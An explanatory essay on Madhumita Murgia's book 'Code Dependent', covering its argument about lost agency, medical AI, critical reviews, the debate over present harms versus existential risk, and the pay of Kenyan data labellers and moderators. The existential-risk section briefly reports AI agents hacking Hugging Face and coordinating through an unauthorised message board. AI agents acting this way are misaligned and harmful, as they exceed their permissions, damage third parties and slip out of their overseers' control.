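# Madhumita Murgia's "Code Dependent" (2024): AI's effects on ordinary lives

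## How the book was made and what it argues

*Code Dependent: Living in the Shadow of AI* (2024), by Madhumita Murgia, is a book of reportage about people whose lives artificial intelligence (AI) has already changed. Murgia is the first AI editor of the Financial Times. Picador published the book in Britain in March 2024, and Henry Holt published it in the United States that June. Murgia writes about a doctor, a poet, a delivery courier, refugees, parents and activists, and keeps Silicon Valley mostly in the background. She has variously said that the book covers eight, nine and ten countries.

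Murgia studied biology and clinical immunology at Oxford and worked on HIV vaccines before joining Wired UK in 2012. She moved to The Telegraph and then, in 2016, to the Financial Times, which made her AI editor in early 2023. She told Publishers Weekly that she became curious in 2014 about the advertisements that follow people around the internet and the data behind them. She asked Eyeota, an advertising-technology firm, what her own browser had revealed about her. According to The Week's *Code Dependent* (2024), the answer included a supposedly anonymous profile of her by Experian, a credit-rating agency that also trades in personal data. The profile covered where she lived and worked, her spending, the holidays she had taken, her level of ambition and her political leanings. Following one person had made an abstract industry easier to see, and she takes the same approach with other people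 in the book.

Murgia got the idea for the book around 2020. She was on maternity leave and had noticed that reporters, herself included, covered the software and its makers but rarely the people it affected, she recalled in Patel and Murgia's *Exploring The Human Stories Behind AI*, a July 2024 podcast. The project took about two years and the writing about 16 months, she told Justin Hendrix in *Finding the Humanity in an Automated World* (2024). Some of the reporting is older. Both main figures of the health chapter had already appeared in the Financial Times' *Trust me, I'm a robot* (2021), a podcast episode with Murgia. She handed in the manuscript two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, she told Esquire in *How To Take Back Your Life From AI* (2024). So the book is mostly about systems that sort, score and schedule people, and chatbots appear chiefly at the end, in Murgia's conversation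 with the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang.

Murgia told the Women's Prize that she realised only partway through the project that the people she had picked were mostly minorities or disadvantaged in some way, and that AI had made most of their lives harder. This led her to the book's hypothesis that technologies meant to reduce inequality may widen it, while power concentrates among a few Californian billionaires. Because she found her dozen people first and generalised from them afterwards, their stories can show how a harm comes about but not how common it is. People for whom a system worked without trouble were also less likely to come to her attention.

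### What Murgia means by AI

Murgia defines AI as "complex statistical software applied to finding patterns in large sets of real-world data" (Kirkus Reviews, *Code Dependent*). Generative tools such as ChatGPT, which produce text or images, are a subset.

An algorithm is a set of steps that a computer follows to turn inputs into an output, such as a score or a wage. A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour comes from statistical patterns in data rather than from rules written by hand. Such a model is a black box if people can see its inputs and outputs but not how it gets from one to the other.

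Murgia defines AI in deliberately unglamorous terms, telling Publishers Weekly that these systems are "probabilistic software", with no consciousness or cognition. Such software will always get some cases wrong, and she repeatedly asks who, if anyone, catches the errors.

The ten chapters, between an introduction and an epilogue, move outwards from the individual to the state and society:

- "Your Livelihood": the workers who label data so that models can learn from it
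- "Your Body": deepfake pornography, meaning fake sexual images of real people
- "Your Identity": facial recognition
- "Your Health": diagnosis
- "Your Freedom": Amsterdam's lists of likely young offenders
- "Your Safety Net": a forecast of teenage pregnancies in Salta, Argentina
- "Your Boss": the apps that direct couriers
- "Your Rights": lawyers who fight algorithms
- "Your Future": surveillance in China
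- "Your Society": generative AI and creative work

### From opaque models to lost agency

In *Book of the Week*, an extract from the book in the Idler magazine, Murgia (2025) writes that AI models get their power from statistical connections that people often cannot see. This also makes the models' reasoning opaque, even to the people who built them.

Her example comes from the Covid-19 pandemic, when researchers wanted to train models to recognise Covid from chest X-rays. As a control group, they used a collection of pneumonia X-rays, which happened to come from children aged one to five. A model can learn to use any feature that separates the two groups, and a small child's ribcage is much easier to detect than the traces of a virus, so the models learned to tell children from adults. They would have scored well on further images from the same two collections but been useless for an adult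 with ordinary pneumonia.

Murgia concludes that such systems have "unknowable cognitive patterns", which seems too strong for this case. People had chosen the wrong data, and somebody worked this out from the patients' ages, which anyone could check without following the model's calculations. The example does support a narrower but still worrying claim that a model can give right answers for a wrong reason, and that the answers alone won't show this.

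People rarely know when institutions use these models on them. Those who find out, Murgia writes, usually can't learn more, because the company claims the workings as intellectual property and the institution either trusts the output blindly or does not understand it. A company could end this secrecy immediately by publishing the workings, though that would not remove the opacity of a neural network. Responsibility then becomes unclear, because people who have lost control over an outcome find it harder to answer for it, and companies can blame software, which cannot be tried in court.

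This part of the argument doesn't depend on machine learning. Murgia compares the loss of agency to the Post Office scandal, in which Britain's Post Office prosecuted hundreds of sub-postmasters over shortfalls that Horizon, a conventional accounting system, had wrongly reported. The comparison supports her warning about trusting computers over people, but it also suggests that much of what she describes predates AI and would persist even if AI models were perfectly transparent.

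The last step concerns agency, a person's control over their own actions and the consequences. Murgia takes the idea from Albert Bandura, a Stanford psychologist who argued in the 1980s that people contribute to their circumstances and are not just products of them. Bandura held that they do this individually, collectively by pooling knowledge and power, and through proxies, who are people with expertise or resources, such as doctors, police officers and elected representatives, whom they trust to act for them.

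Murgia thinks that automated systems erode individual and proxy agency together. A mother who cannot find out why her son is on a police list has lost some control of her own. If the official she appeals to can neither explain the score nor overrule it, her proxy has lost control too, and she has nobody left to ask. The loss of proxy agency is the less familiar part of the argument and probably the best, since it explains why putting a human in the process may not help if that person has no power to act.

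Collective agency, on the other hand, has grown, which Murgia calls unexpected. She argues that the systems' opacity, rigidity, constant changes and lack of regulation push people to band together. Couriers who suspect they are underpaid, for example, have stronger evidence if they compare many trips. Armin Samii, a computer scientist and courier, built an app to help gather such evidence. According to Data & Society's *Living in the Shadow of AI and Data*, it compared the miles a courier had travelled with the miles Uber claimed. Speaking to Esquire, Murgia also cited the Hollywood strikes and new unions of gig workers in Africa, Latin America and Asia.

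Pan Macmillan, Picador's parent company, says in its jacket copy that AI is stripping away "our collective and individual sense of agency", which partly contradicts what Murgia wrote. Her own account is more interesting, but it needs a caveat. People who organise against a system have shown that they want control back, but whether they get it depends on what they win.

### Medicine as the hopeful case

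Murgia says the book is not a case against AI. She told The Week that the people in her stories suffered less from defects in the software than from "human failures" in how institutions used it. She described herself to Hendrix as a realist who had moved away from the optimism of her Wired days without becoming a pessimist. She backs this up in the health chapter.

Dr Ashita Singh is head of medicine at a Christian hospital in Chinchpada, a village in the Nandurbar district of Maharashtra, in western India. By Murgia's account, the hospital serves about a million people, most of them from an indigenous community. Tuberculosis is common there and treatable, but many patients never get a diagnosis, so they infect others and die. Singh told the NZ Herald that people often arrive "very, very ill" before anyone has examined them. She has been testing and helping to develop software from the Indian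 company Qure.ai that checks chest X-rays for signs of the disease. A cheap tool like this can quickly screen a large population and identify those who most need a doctor.

Murgia worries about what follows if it works. One concern is automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's answer over one's own judgement. Open Magazine's *A Manifesto for AI Users* reports that when Murgia raised this with Singh, Singh replied that she cared about affordable care, and saw a risk of AI becoming the master only where a practitioner was not grounded in "good medicine". Her answer is reassuring about her own practice, but some other users will be badly trained or exhausted.

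Her other worry is a two-class system in which human care becomes the premium product and everyone else gets the flawed general-purpose tool. How serious this is depends on what care people would get without the tool. The NZ Herald also described a hospital director in a similarly poor country who had taught himself to read X-rays and asked radiologist friends far away when he was unsure. For patients like his, software does not displace a radiologist, because there is none. The worry would become more serious if a government later saw the software as a reason not to train any.

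The evidence on the tool since then is encouraging but limited. Devex reported the case of a 60-year-old farmer in Gadchiroli, another district of Maharashtra, whose local doctors had found fluid in his lungs but no cause. A hospital nearly six hours from his village, equipped with Qure.ai's software, diagnosed tuberculosis the same day. By May 2025, according to Science Chronicle (2025), hospitals and clinics in more than 50 countries were using the tuberculosis tool, qXR, including about 150 sites across 24 Indian states. But Shibu Vijayan, Qure.ai's medical director for global health, said it was not in use at scale anywhere in India and would make no impact until it was.

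Murgia's other medical case concerns Ziad Obermeyer, an emergency physician and machine-learning researcher at Berkeley. Black patients in the United States often report more pain than doctors would expect from their scans, and doctors tend to attribute the difference to causes outside the body, such as stress or systemic racism. Obermeyer and his co-authors tested this explanation on knee pain. Researchers usually train medical models on doctors' readings, so the models also miss what doctors miss. Obermeyer's team instead trained theirs to predict from the X-ray how much pain the patient had reported.

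Emma Pierson, David Cutler, Jure Leskovec and colleagues, including Obermeyer, published the results in *An algorithmic approach to reducing unexplained pain disparities in underserved populations* (2021). Radiologists' standard severity grades accounted for 9% of the gap in pain between Black and white patients, while the model's predictions accounted for 43%. A large part of the gap was therefore visible in the knee, though more than half remained unexplained.

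Murgia told Hendrix that researchers can now look for what is biologically different about Black patients' knees, but the study does not show that such a difference exists. It found much the same pattern for poorer and less educated patients, which suggests that the standard grades miss kinds of damage more common among disadvantaged people in general.

Obermeyer's model is as much a black box as any in the book, but its result was useful without anyone seeing inside it, because it gave researchers something to investigate and did not decide anyone's treatment. Murgia made a similar distinction when she told Hendrix that using AI to brainstorm or summarise a meeting is different from using it where it can change someone's job or health, and that it should stay out of those areas until people know how to audit it.

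### The Vatican and the ten questions

The book closes at the Vatican with the Rome Call for AI Ethics, a charter of principles that a Vatican institute, Microsoft, IBM and others signed in February 2020. Kahn (2020) reported in *In A.I., what would Jesus do?* that the charter rules out using AI to exploit people, especially the most vulnerable. The signatories commit to transparency, inclusion, accountability, impartiality, reliability, and security and privacy.

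Murgia was present in January 2023 when Jewish and Muslim leaders joined the Catholic signatories. According to AI and Faith, the three who signed were Archbishop Vincenzo Paglia, Chief Rabbi Eliezer Simha Weisz and Sheikh Al Mahfoudh Bin Bayyah, who stood in for his father, the Islamic jurist Abdallah bin Bayyah. The elder Bin Bayyah spoke by video link and asked who should answer for an AI's mistakes, a question Murgia also asks. The National Catholic Reporter wrote that representatives of 11 world religions attended a conference in Hiroshima in July 2024, where those from Eastern faiths signed.

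The Rome Call is a slightly odd place to finish, since it is voluntary and Murgia told Esquire that AI needs laws. She said the dozens of codes of conduct of recent years were all self-regulation.

Her own contribution is a checklist of ten questions, for anyone who wants to "use, protest or simply understand" AI. She described about half of them to Hendrix:

- What is a fair global wage for the people who label data?
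- What is the value of the writing, music and other work that companies have scraped to train generative AI, and how should its makers get paid?
- Who oversees the outcome when a system decides on benefits, hospital care or bail, and "holds the pen" when it goes wrong?
- Is there a human to appeal to, or a human alternative to the system?
- Can its users be sure that it breaks none of the rules they would apply to any other device or system, and if not, why are they rolling it out?

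The model for the list came from her husband, a former quantum physicist. Murgia wanted the list to be as simple and durable as the DiVincenzo criteria, the conditions that any working quantum computer must meet, whatever its hardware. For example, it must hold its quantum states long enough to compute with them and let someone read out the result. The physicist David DiVincenzo set out five criteria for computing and two more for communication long before anyone had a practical machine, and researchers still use them.

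The analogy is loose, because a laboratory can check whether its device meets DiVincenzo's conditions, whereas there is no agreed standard for fair wages, and AI was already in use by 2024. Power is a further difficulty, since a courier can put such questions to Uber but has no means of making it reply. Murgia places her questions above regulation and hopes they will inform it. Some would be easier to turn into law than others. A legislature can write down a right of appeal to a human, or a duty to show that a system is safe before using it on people, like the one makers of medicines already have.

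## Reviews, prizes and the dispute over which AI harms come first

*Code Dependent* was shortlisted for the first Women's Prize for Non-Fiction in 2024. The organisers created the prize because non-fiction by women gets less press coverage and lower advances than non-fiction by men. The historian Suzannah Lipscomb, who chaired the judges, said in an interview with Cal Flyn, *Recent Nonfiction Highlights* (2024), that the panel considered about 120 books and that at least two judges read each one. They chose a longlist of 16 and a shortlist of six. Naomi Klein won with *Doppelganger*, which starts with people confusing her with the writer Naomi Wolf and moves on to conspiracy culture.

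The judges looked for originality, excellence and accessibility. Lipscomb took accessibility to mean a compelling read, and thought each judge had understood it differently. She valued the change of viewpoint in Murgia's book. Readers meet people who label pictures of roads or monitor social media all day, where they might have expected the big technology companies and the men who run them. She also noticed that Murgia includes some benefits of AI. The book left her "never wanting to accept cookies again", a slightly odd lesson, since refusing cookies would not help a courier or a boy on a police list.

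In its shortlist announcement, the Women's Prize (2024) praised all six books for their writing and original perspectives. A place on that list is good evidence that the book is well written and that most people will learn something new from it. Excellence in research was one of the criteria, but the judges had 120 books to read and are unlikely to have checked Murgia's explanations of machine learning.

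Reviewers in the trade press liked the reporting. Kirkus Reviews gave the book a star, its mark for exceptional titles. Its reviewer thought the people were vividly drawn and that their stories showed how far rich countries are implicated in harms that poorer ones suffer. The Publishers Weekly reviewer valued the lack of grandeur in Murgia's account of systems that, behind the promises, "merely automate" the careless and unaccountable management that workers and citizens already put up with.

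The Deccan Herald reviewer admired the book's empathy and attention to agency, but concluded that "AI is out to compromise our agency", as though the software had intentions. Murgia defines AI as statistical software, which has no intentions, and she mostly blames the people who deploy it.

The stories also seem to have been useful to policymakers. Murgia told Patel that she had met senators' chiefs of staff and others in Washington who were "kind of shocked" because they had never come across real-life examples like hers. This is her own account, but it is plausible, and a more rigorous book might well not have had that effect.

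### Oldfield's critique

Marie Oldfield, who reviewed the book for the LSE Review of Books, found the case studies compelling but almost everything around them weak. She complained that Murgia explains neither her method nor her choice of subjects, and that a clear theme emerges only on page 267, where Murgia says the pattern she has found is the extent of AI's impact on refugees, migrants, precarious workers, minorities and women.

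The complaint about purpose is only partly right, because Murgia does state one in the introduction. In a passage quoted by Open Magazine, she asks how AI is "changing what it means to be human" and hopes that her subjects' experiences will provide an answer. But this purpose is so broad that almost any story would fit it.

The complaint about method would apply to nearly any book of reportage, because reporters follow leads and go where people will talk to them rather than drawing samples. Murgia acknowledges this in at least one place, calling her interviews with a dozen or so gig workers in four countries "a drop in the ocean".

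Murgia's choice of people becomes a problem when she generalises from them, because her conclusions then depend on why she chose them. The Kirkus reviewer believed she had consciously focused on the "global precariat", people around the world without secure work. If she set out to find such people, the pattern on page 267 is a product of her search and isn't evidence about AI. It is weak evidence if she noticed the pattern only partway through, as she told the Women's Prize. A page on how she found each person would have helped.

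Oldfield also calls the research cherry-picked, saying Murgia admits to finding references by browsing papers from a few media-friendly AI figures. Open Magazine's reviewer had nearly the opposite view, praising Murgia for introducing scholars "far from the mainstream". Both reviewers could be right, since a scholar can be marginal in the industry and still well known to journalists, but only the book's full text and notes could settle the question. Oldfield lists topics she thinks the book neglects, such as dehumanisation and the lack of education about algorithms, but does not name a study that Murgia should have used.

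The technical charges are harder to assess. Oldfield says Murgia never defines "algorithm", misinterprets "clean data set" and describes machine-learning models incorrectly on page 9. But Oldfield doesn't quote that description or say what is wrong with it, so checking this charge also requires the book's full text.

Murgia's interviews suggest that she understands the main idea of machine learning but is imprecise about the details. In Publishers Weekly's *I Robot PW Talks with Madhumita Murgia* (2024), she says that humans do the training, by drawing boxes and labelling text. Strictly, people supply the labels and a computer does the training, adjusting the numbers inside the model until its outputs fit the examples. Language models also learn mostly from unlabelled text. Murgia told Hendrix that people can adjust a system's weights so that its variables count for more or less. This fairly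 describes a simple scoring formula, but in a neural network the training process sets the weights, often billions of them, and few correspond to anything a person would call a variable.

None of this weakens the stories much. The missing definition may weaken them more, because a points system that officials wrote by hand and a model trained on past cases fail in different ways, and someone challenging them needs different evidence for each.

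Oldfield is right that bias need not come from poor data. In Obermeyer's knee research, it came from the doctors' readings rather than the X-rays. Oldfield is less convincing when she treats Murgia's description of huge numbers of non-technical people classifying images as a sign that Murgia doesn't know how algorithms are designed. Companies do pay people to do this, because many models need labelled examples.

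Oldfield criticises the book's balance, saying Murgia guides readers towards strong views and avoids discussing the good and bad sides of a technology together, for instance by leaving out the harmless uses of deepfake software. This criticism does not hold for the whole book, because in the health chapter Murgia presents a useful tool, the doctor who wants it and the ways it might go wrong. She told Hendrix that the whole book was "fighting against the black and white perception of AI".

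Oldfield's best point, though, is probably a narrower one about the same chapter. Murgia treats facial recognition as an invasion of privacy, yet accepts, without mentioning consent, software that uses patients' X-rays. A patient gets a diagnosis in return, while a passer-by gets nothing from a camera. That difference would justify running the software on the patient's own X-ray, but not letting a company keep the image to improve a product it sells. A poor patient with no other hospital nearby is also badly placed to refuse.

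Oldfield's broadest objection is that the book is really about workers' rights, refugees' rights and the global economy, and only nominally about AI. This description is largely correct, and the Publishers Weekly reviewer considered much the same quality a strength. But Murgia still needs to explain what AI adds, and Oldfield asks why an algorithm that dismisses a worker is different from a manager who does the same. Murgia told Hendrix that the difference is scale, because a system's errors multiply when nobody catches them, in a way that one person's errors would not.

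### Siddiqi's political objection

In a review for The Wire, Huzaifa Omair Siddiqi, who teaches English at Ashoka University in India, thinks the book isn't political enough. He praises Murgia for skillfully connecting her encounters and for drawing attention to workers who usually go unseen. But he argues that discussing AI in either ethical or technological terms hides "a political problem".

His argument starts from the economist Yanis Varoufakis, who holds that capitalism has given way to "technofeudalism". In Varoufakis's view, the big technology companies now make money mainly by owning platforms that other businesses need and charging them rent for access, rather than by making and selling goods. A food-delivery app, for example, takes a cut from each restaurant, and its algorithm determines which ones customers see first.

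Siddiqi connects this to Karl Marx's account of commodities. A shopper who buys rice enters a relation with the farmer, the trucker and the wholesaler, but sees only money and a packet. Siddiqi thinks data now hides people's whole lives in the same way. Whatever they do, at work or just walking around with a phone, produces data. Companies treat that data as the valuable thing while the lives behind it disappear from view, and a list of ethical questions about the software does not change this.

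Murgia pays more attention to politics than this suggests. The concentration of power in a few companies was a main theme of her conversation in Suri and Murgia's *Madhumita Murgia on Addressing Unintended Harms of AI* (2024). She told Hendrix that even governments struggle to rein these companies in. She also told him why she ended the book at the Vatican. A rabbi there had said to her that religious leaders had made huge mistakes over the centuries, largely because of power, and she saw the same danger in today's technology companies.

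Still, Siddiqi has found a real gap between Murgia's diagnosis and her remedy. If the trouble is that a few companies hold too much power, her ten questions, though good, won't reduce it. But Siddiqi doesn't offer a remedy either. He ends his review with the thought that people depend on one another, which is even less useful to a courier than Murgia's checklist. The theory is also doubtful in places. Couriers in the book are arguing about pay for miles travelled, a dispute that a nineteenth-century factory worker would have recognised and that needs no new theory of value to explain.

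### Present harms and existential risk

The other dispute is over whether people should worry first about existential risk from AI, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of human control, or about the harm AI is already doing. Murgia complained to Hendrix in June 2024 that people were discussing "a far future where AI might wipe out humanity" and avoiding the question of whom AI was already harming. She largely blamed the people who build the technology, who she said tend to look past messy human problems.

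Murgia knew the opposing view well. Before the book came out, she and Thornhill co-hosted a Financial Times podcast series on the subject, which began with *Superintelligent AI*. Their guests included Yoshua Bengio, an AI pioneer who is worried about existential risk; Yann LeCun, then head of AI at Meta, who isn't; and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been warning of that risk for more than two decades.

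There is a good case for her order of priorities, since present harms have identifiable victims and governments could act on many of them now. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), a response to a public statement on extinction risk by AI scientists and executives, adds that a negligent or malicious person with AI could do whatever damage a rogue AI might eventually do, and much sooner, so the human user is the more urgent problem.

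In *Beyond the robot apocalypse*, Jecker, Atuire and colleagues (2024) would start with the power of AI companies, whose pursuit of profit can blind people to discrimination and labour exploitation. They recommend listening to the communities harmed, which is broadly what Murgia did.

The main reply is that some risks need attention before anyone has experienced them. The philosopher Huw Price, a former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, makes this argument in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), answering a Nature editorial that told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". Price appeals to the ordinary risk-management principle that the worse a failure would be, the more unlikely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. By this principle, critics who think extinction deserves less attention would have to show that it is extremely improbable,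 not just speculative.

Few experts seem to think the risk of human extinction from AI is negligible. In one survey of machine-learning researchers, the median respondent put the chance that human-level AI would lead to an outcome such as extinction at 5%. Such estimates are little better than guesses, but even if the true chance were a tenth of that, it would still be 1 in 200.

Murgia finds people whom a system has harmed and works backwards to the cause. This is a good way to discover what a welfare algorithm does, but it can't detect harms that haven't happened yet, and it could never be used to study human extinction because no one would be left to interview.

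Price also asks why people shouldn't care about both kinds of risk, and several writers deny that the two compete. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political damage from existing systems can make other existential risks worse. Murgia also shares some aims and worries with people who fear extinction. She told Hendrix that there should be far more investment in the science of auditing AI, and she worried about a race between companies and between the United States and China.

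AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) takes a position between the two camps. The organisation works on current harms and says it takes long-term risks seriously, but it objects that superintelligence gets too much attention while highly capable models already need governing. This is a more defensible version of Murgia's complaint because it is about how attention is divided between the risks.

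Whether talk of extinction distracts people is an empirical question. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the claim that it does into steps and casts doubt on each one. If the talk distracts by increasing hype and investment, then hype and investment must have increased, the talk must have caused the increase, and the increase must have drawn attention away from present harms. The paper offers the simpler explanation for the first two steps that ChatGPT brought in the money and the rapid development then made people worry about extinction.

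Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the claim on individuals in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online survey experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in total. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

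Some participants read five headlines, with opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read five about its immediate harms, others read five about its benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that differences in tone would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how large their impact would be.

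As one would expect, the existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If they also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table shows how far those ratings differed from the control group's. The adjusted P-value accounts for the number of hypotheses the researchers tested, and by convention a value below 0.05 is statistically significant.

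| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Only one of the seven changes is in the direction Murgia's complaint would predict. It falls just short of statistical significance, and the larger third study did not replicate it. The paper's title is slightly stronger than Hoes and Gilardi's conclusion that they found no consistent evidence of distraction. But the result is fairly convincing about individuals. Participants also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones regardless of what they had read, so the public does not seem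 to share the preoccupation Murgia describes.

The experiments are much weaker evidence about institutions. A participant can rate two worries highly, but a parliamentary committee has a limited number of hearings and a newspaper has a limited number of reporters. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that the finding leaves questions open about funding, expertise, agenda-setting and regulators' attention. Murgia's claim is partly about institutions, because she was talking about a conversation that society was having or avoiding. Testing it would require counting hearings, grants and articles before and after existential risk became a prominent topic.

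Events in 2026 have made the phrase "far future" harder to defend. In August, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarised an inquiry by METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, into OpenAI agents that had hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be working separately had used an unauthorised message board. The incident was far less serious than extinction, but it was a loss of control, and Hugging Face was its victim.

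Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in January that the world was "considerably closer to real danger in 2026 than we were in 2023", according to SiliconANGLE (2026). By mid-September he, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk had all backed a slowdown, according to IBTimes UK's *Chris Murphy Says AI Industry 'Can't' Protect Americans* (2026). The article was about Murphy, a US senator, who said days later that he did not trust the companies to keep jobs secure. In that instance, at least, debate about extreme risks did not prevent debate about the more immediate risk to jobs.

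It is unclear whether Murgia has changed her mind. She was still the Financial Times' AI editor in 2026, and appeared on its podcast that year to discuss Google DeepMind's position in the AI race. De Balie's undated page for its event *Computer Says Criminal* reports her view that AI is often "ungovernable" as well as opaque, and therefore dangerous. The event was about exam grades, student finance and false accusations of benefit fraud, though someone worried about superintelligence could also have called AI ungovernable.

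## Do data labellers, content moderators and couriers gain or lose?

Murgia starts the book with people who do paid work for AI companies. She found that most of the data labellers she met were better off than before, so it isn't obvious that anyone has wronged them. Yet harms to these workers should be the easiest to establish, since they are happening now and the workers can describe them.

### What labellers do and earn

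The BBC's *Why Big Tech pays poor Kenyans to teach self-driving cars* describes the work through Brenda, a 26-year-old single mother from Kibera, a huge informal settlement in Nairobi. She opens a photograph of a street and uses her mouse to trace the people, cars, road signs, lane markings and even the sky. A model learns from her outlines. After training on many thousands of such pictures, it can pick out a pedestrian on a street nobody has labelled.

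Brenda worked for Samasource, now Sama, the outsourcing company Murgia visited in Nairobi. Murgia told Vieira, who interviewed her for LSE Business Review, that the labellers there earned about $3 an hour. Most came from Kibera and had done manual jobs before, such as selling chicken patties on the street or cleaning houses. Some could now put their children through school or rent a better home. But they worked to hourly targets with limited breaks, often did not know who their client was, and could not raise complaints. Murgia told Hendrix that many had signed agreements that barred them from telling anyone, even a lawyer, whom they were working for.

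In Sofia, Bulgaria, Murgia met freelancers who labelled data at home for $4 an hour. Most were women who had fled wars in the Middle East, and Murgia found their work "very uplifting". One of them, Hiba (also spelled Heba), an Iraqi supporting her husband and three children, liked to work in the evenings. When a new shift system prevented this, she complained directly to the client, and the platform suspended her for a month.

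Oldfield objects that Murgia calls the wages low without putting them in context. At 40 hours a week, $3 an hour comes to about $520 a month. From May 2022, the minimum wage for a general labourer in Nairobi was about 15,200 Kenyan shillings a month, then worth roughly $130.

Other published figures for Kenya are lower than Murgia's. The 2018 figure in the table comes from Boing Boing's *Kenyans from "the toughest neighborhood on earth" trace pixels all day* (2018), and the moderators' pay comes from ABC News' *Facebook loses jurisdiction appeal in Kenyan court*. Billy Perrigo reported the OpenAI project's pay in Time in January 2023. The last two rows come from *Data Work Under Big Tech Is A Form Of Modern Slavery*, in which Joan Kinyua and Michael Geoffrey Asia, former data workers who co-founded Kenya's Data Labellers Association, spoke to Kalia.

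| Workers | Published pay | Full-time month | Multiple of $130 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sama labellers, according to Murgia | $3 an hour | $520 | 4.0 |
| Facebook moderators at Sama | 60,000 shillings a month | $414 | 3.2 |
| Junior labellers on Sama's OpenAI project | $170 a month plus a bonus of about $70 | $240 | 1.8 |
| Samasource labellers, 2018 | $9 a day | $195 | 1.5 |
| Kenyan data workers, according to Kinyua | $2 an hour | $350 | 2.7 |
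| Young data workers, according to Asia | $200 a month | $200 | 1.5 |

All of these are above the labourer's minimum, though some only modestly. Murgia's figure may be for better-paid staff or before tax. She also calls it the "minimum living wage", which mixes up the legal minimum with what a household needs to live on. Asia's account gives a rough idea of household costs. He said $200 a month feels fine to a 20-year-old living with their parents, but won't cover rent and school fees for someone with a family. By that standard, Murgia's labellers were probably getting by, while many others were not.

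Kinyua compared the $2 an hour paid in Kenya with $30 to $60 in the United States and Europe. Prices in Kenya are very roughly a third of American ones, so $2 buys about what $6 would in the United States. Lower prices therefore explain a small part of the gap, and differences in the tasks may explain some more.

### Data colonialism and the workers' choice

Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias, who study media and technology, call it data colonialism when companies take data from people's lives as colonisers once took land and minerals. Their theory covers anyone with a phone, but it seems to fit places like Nairobi especially well. The Earthbound Report's *Book review* notes that companies in Murgia's stories repeatedly gather data where it is cheap and the law is lax, then sell the resulting products to richer countries. Asia made the same complaint about labour to Kalia. He works on self-driving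 cars but doubts he will see one in Kenya in his lifetime.

The best reply is that the workers chose these jobs because the alternatives were worse. According to Boing Boing, the jobs paid $9 a day in 2018, compared with about $2 in Kibera's informal economy. Colonisers took land by force, whereas a labeller who signs a contract and can then pay school fees has gained something. She would lose it if a campaign against exploitation only made the client leave.

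This seems right as an objection to closing the industry down, but it is a poor defence of the industry's terms. A person with few options will accept any job that is slightly better than the rest, so her acceptance shows only that she gains, not whether her employer could easily pay more. Samasource argued that paying rich-world wages would "distort the local economy". Perhaps it would, but a wage could be well above $9 a day and still far below an American one. Perrigo reported that OpenAI had agreed to pay Sama $12.50 an hour for work that earned labellers $1.32 to $2 an hour after tax. The difference had to cover offices, managers and other costs, but a small pay rise would hardly have made the project unaffordable.

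The reply also assumes that workers know what they are choosing and can try to improve it. Kinyua told Kalia that data workers sign agreements forbidding them to join a union. When she spoke up at Sama, she said, managers began finding mistakes in her work, and her quality score fell from 100% to 56%. She moved to another company, CloudFactory, where she had monthly contracts and no medical cover, and lost that job for secretly doing better-paid tasks for a third firm in the evenings. She was free to leave, so Asia's word "slavery" is too strong for her case. The word is more accurate for another practice Asia described, two weeks of unpaid training tasks.

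Kinyua and her colleagues spent 2024 talking to workers and formally set up the association at the end of that year. They keep its membership secret to protect people's jobs. She says companies respond to organising in one country by moving the work to another, as clothing manufacturers do. In these respects, AI work is ordinary outsourced work, and Murgia herself compared the labellers to factory workers making Gucci shoes.

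Unlike shoemakers, who have to make each new pair, labellers help to build systems that may make their own jobs unnecessary. Once a model has learned to recognise pedestrians, companies need fewer people to label them. Companies increasingly want labels from doctors, lawyers and programmers instead. In September 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI dismissed about 500 general annotators and said it would hire many more specialists. Mercor, which recruits such experts, advertised average pay of more than $85 an hour that year. Murgia describes an early example, refugee doctors from Syria who make diagnoses remotely.

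Kenya has qualified people too, but employers in the industry have not always wanted to hire them. Kinyua, who had trained as a business administrator, told Kalia that applicants at Sama had to present themselves as school-leavers or risk being "overqualified". Labelling has been a way out of poverty for many people, but not a secure one. In April 2026 Sama announced that it would cut 1,108 jobs in Nairobi after losing work for Meta, Facebook's parent company, according to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026).

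### The content moderators

Sama also employed content moderators at the Nairobi review centre that Meta had announced in 2019. They reviewed posts that users had flagged as violent, abusive or illegal and decided whether to keep them online. According to the Earthbound Report's summary of Murgia's chapter, young Kenyans discovered on their first day that their "job in AI" meant looking at child abuse and violence for eight hours a day. They had too few breaks and no mental health support. Companies can use moderators' decisions to train software to recognise similar posts, so moderation is also partly data labelling.

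Hellerstein (2023), in *In Nairobi's Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech*, describes a moderator she calls Wabe, a former university science teacher, who was seeing his friends' faces in the shadows within weeks of starting. The argument that workers choose these jobs is weakest here, because people who learn what a job is only after accepting it did not choose it in any useful sense, and extra pay doesn't undo trauma.

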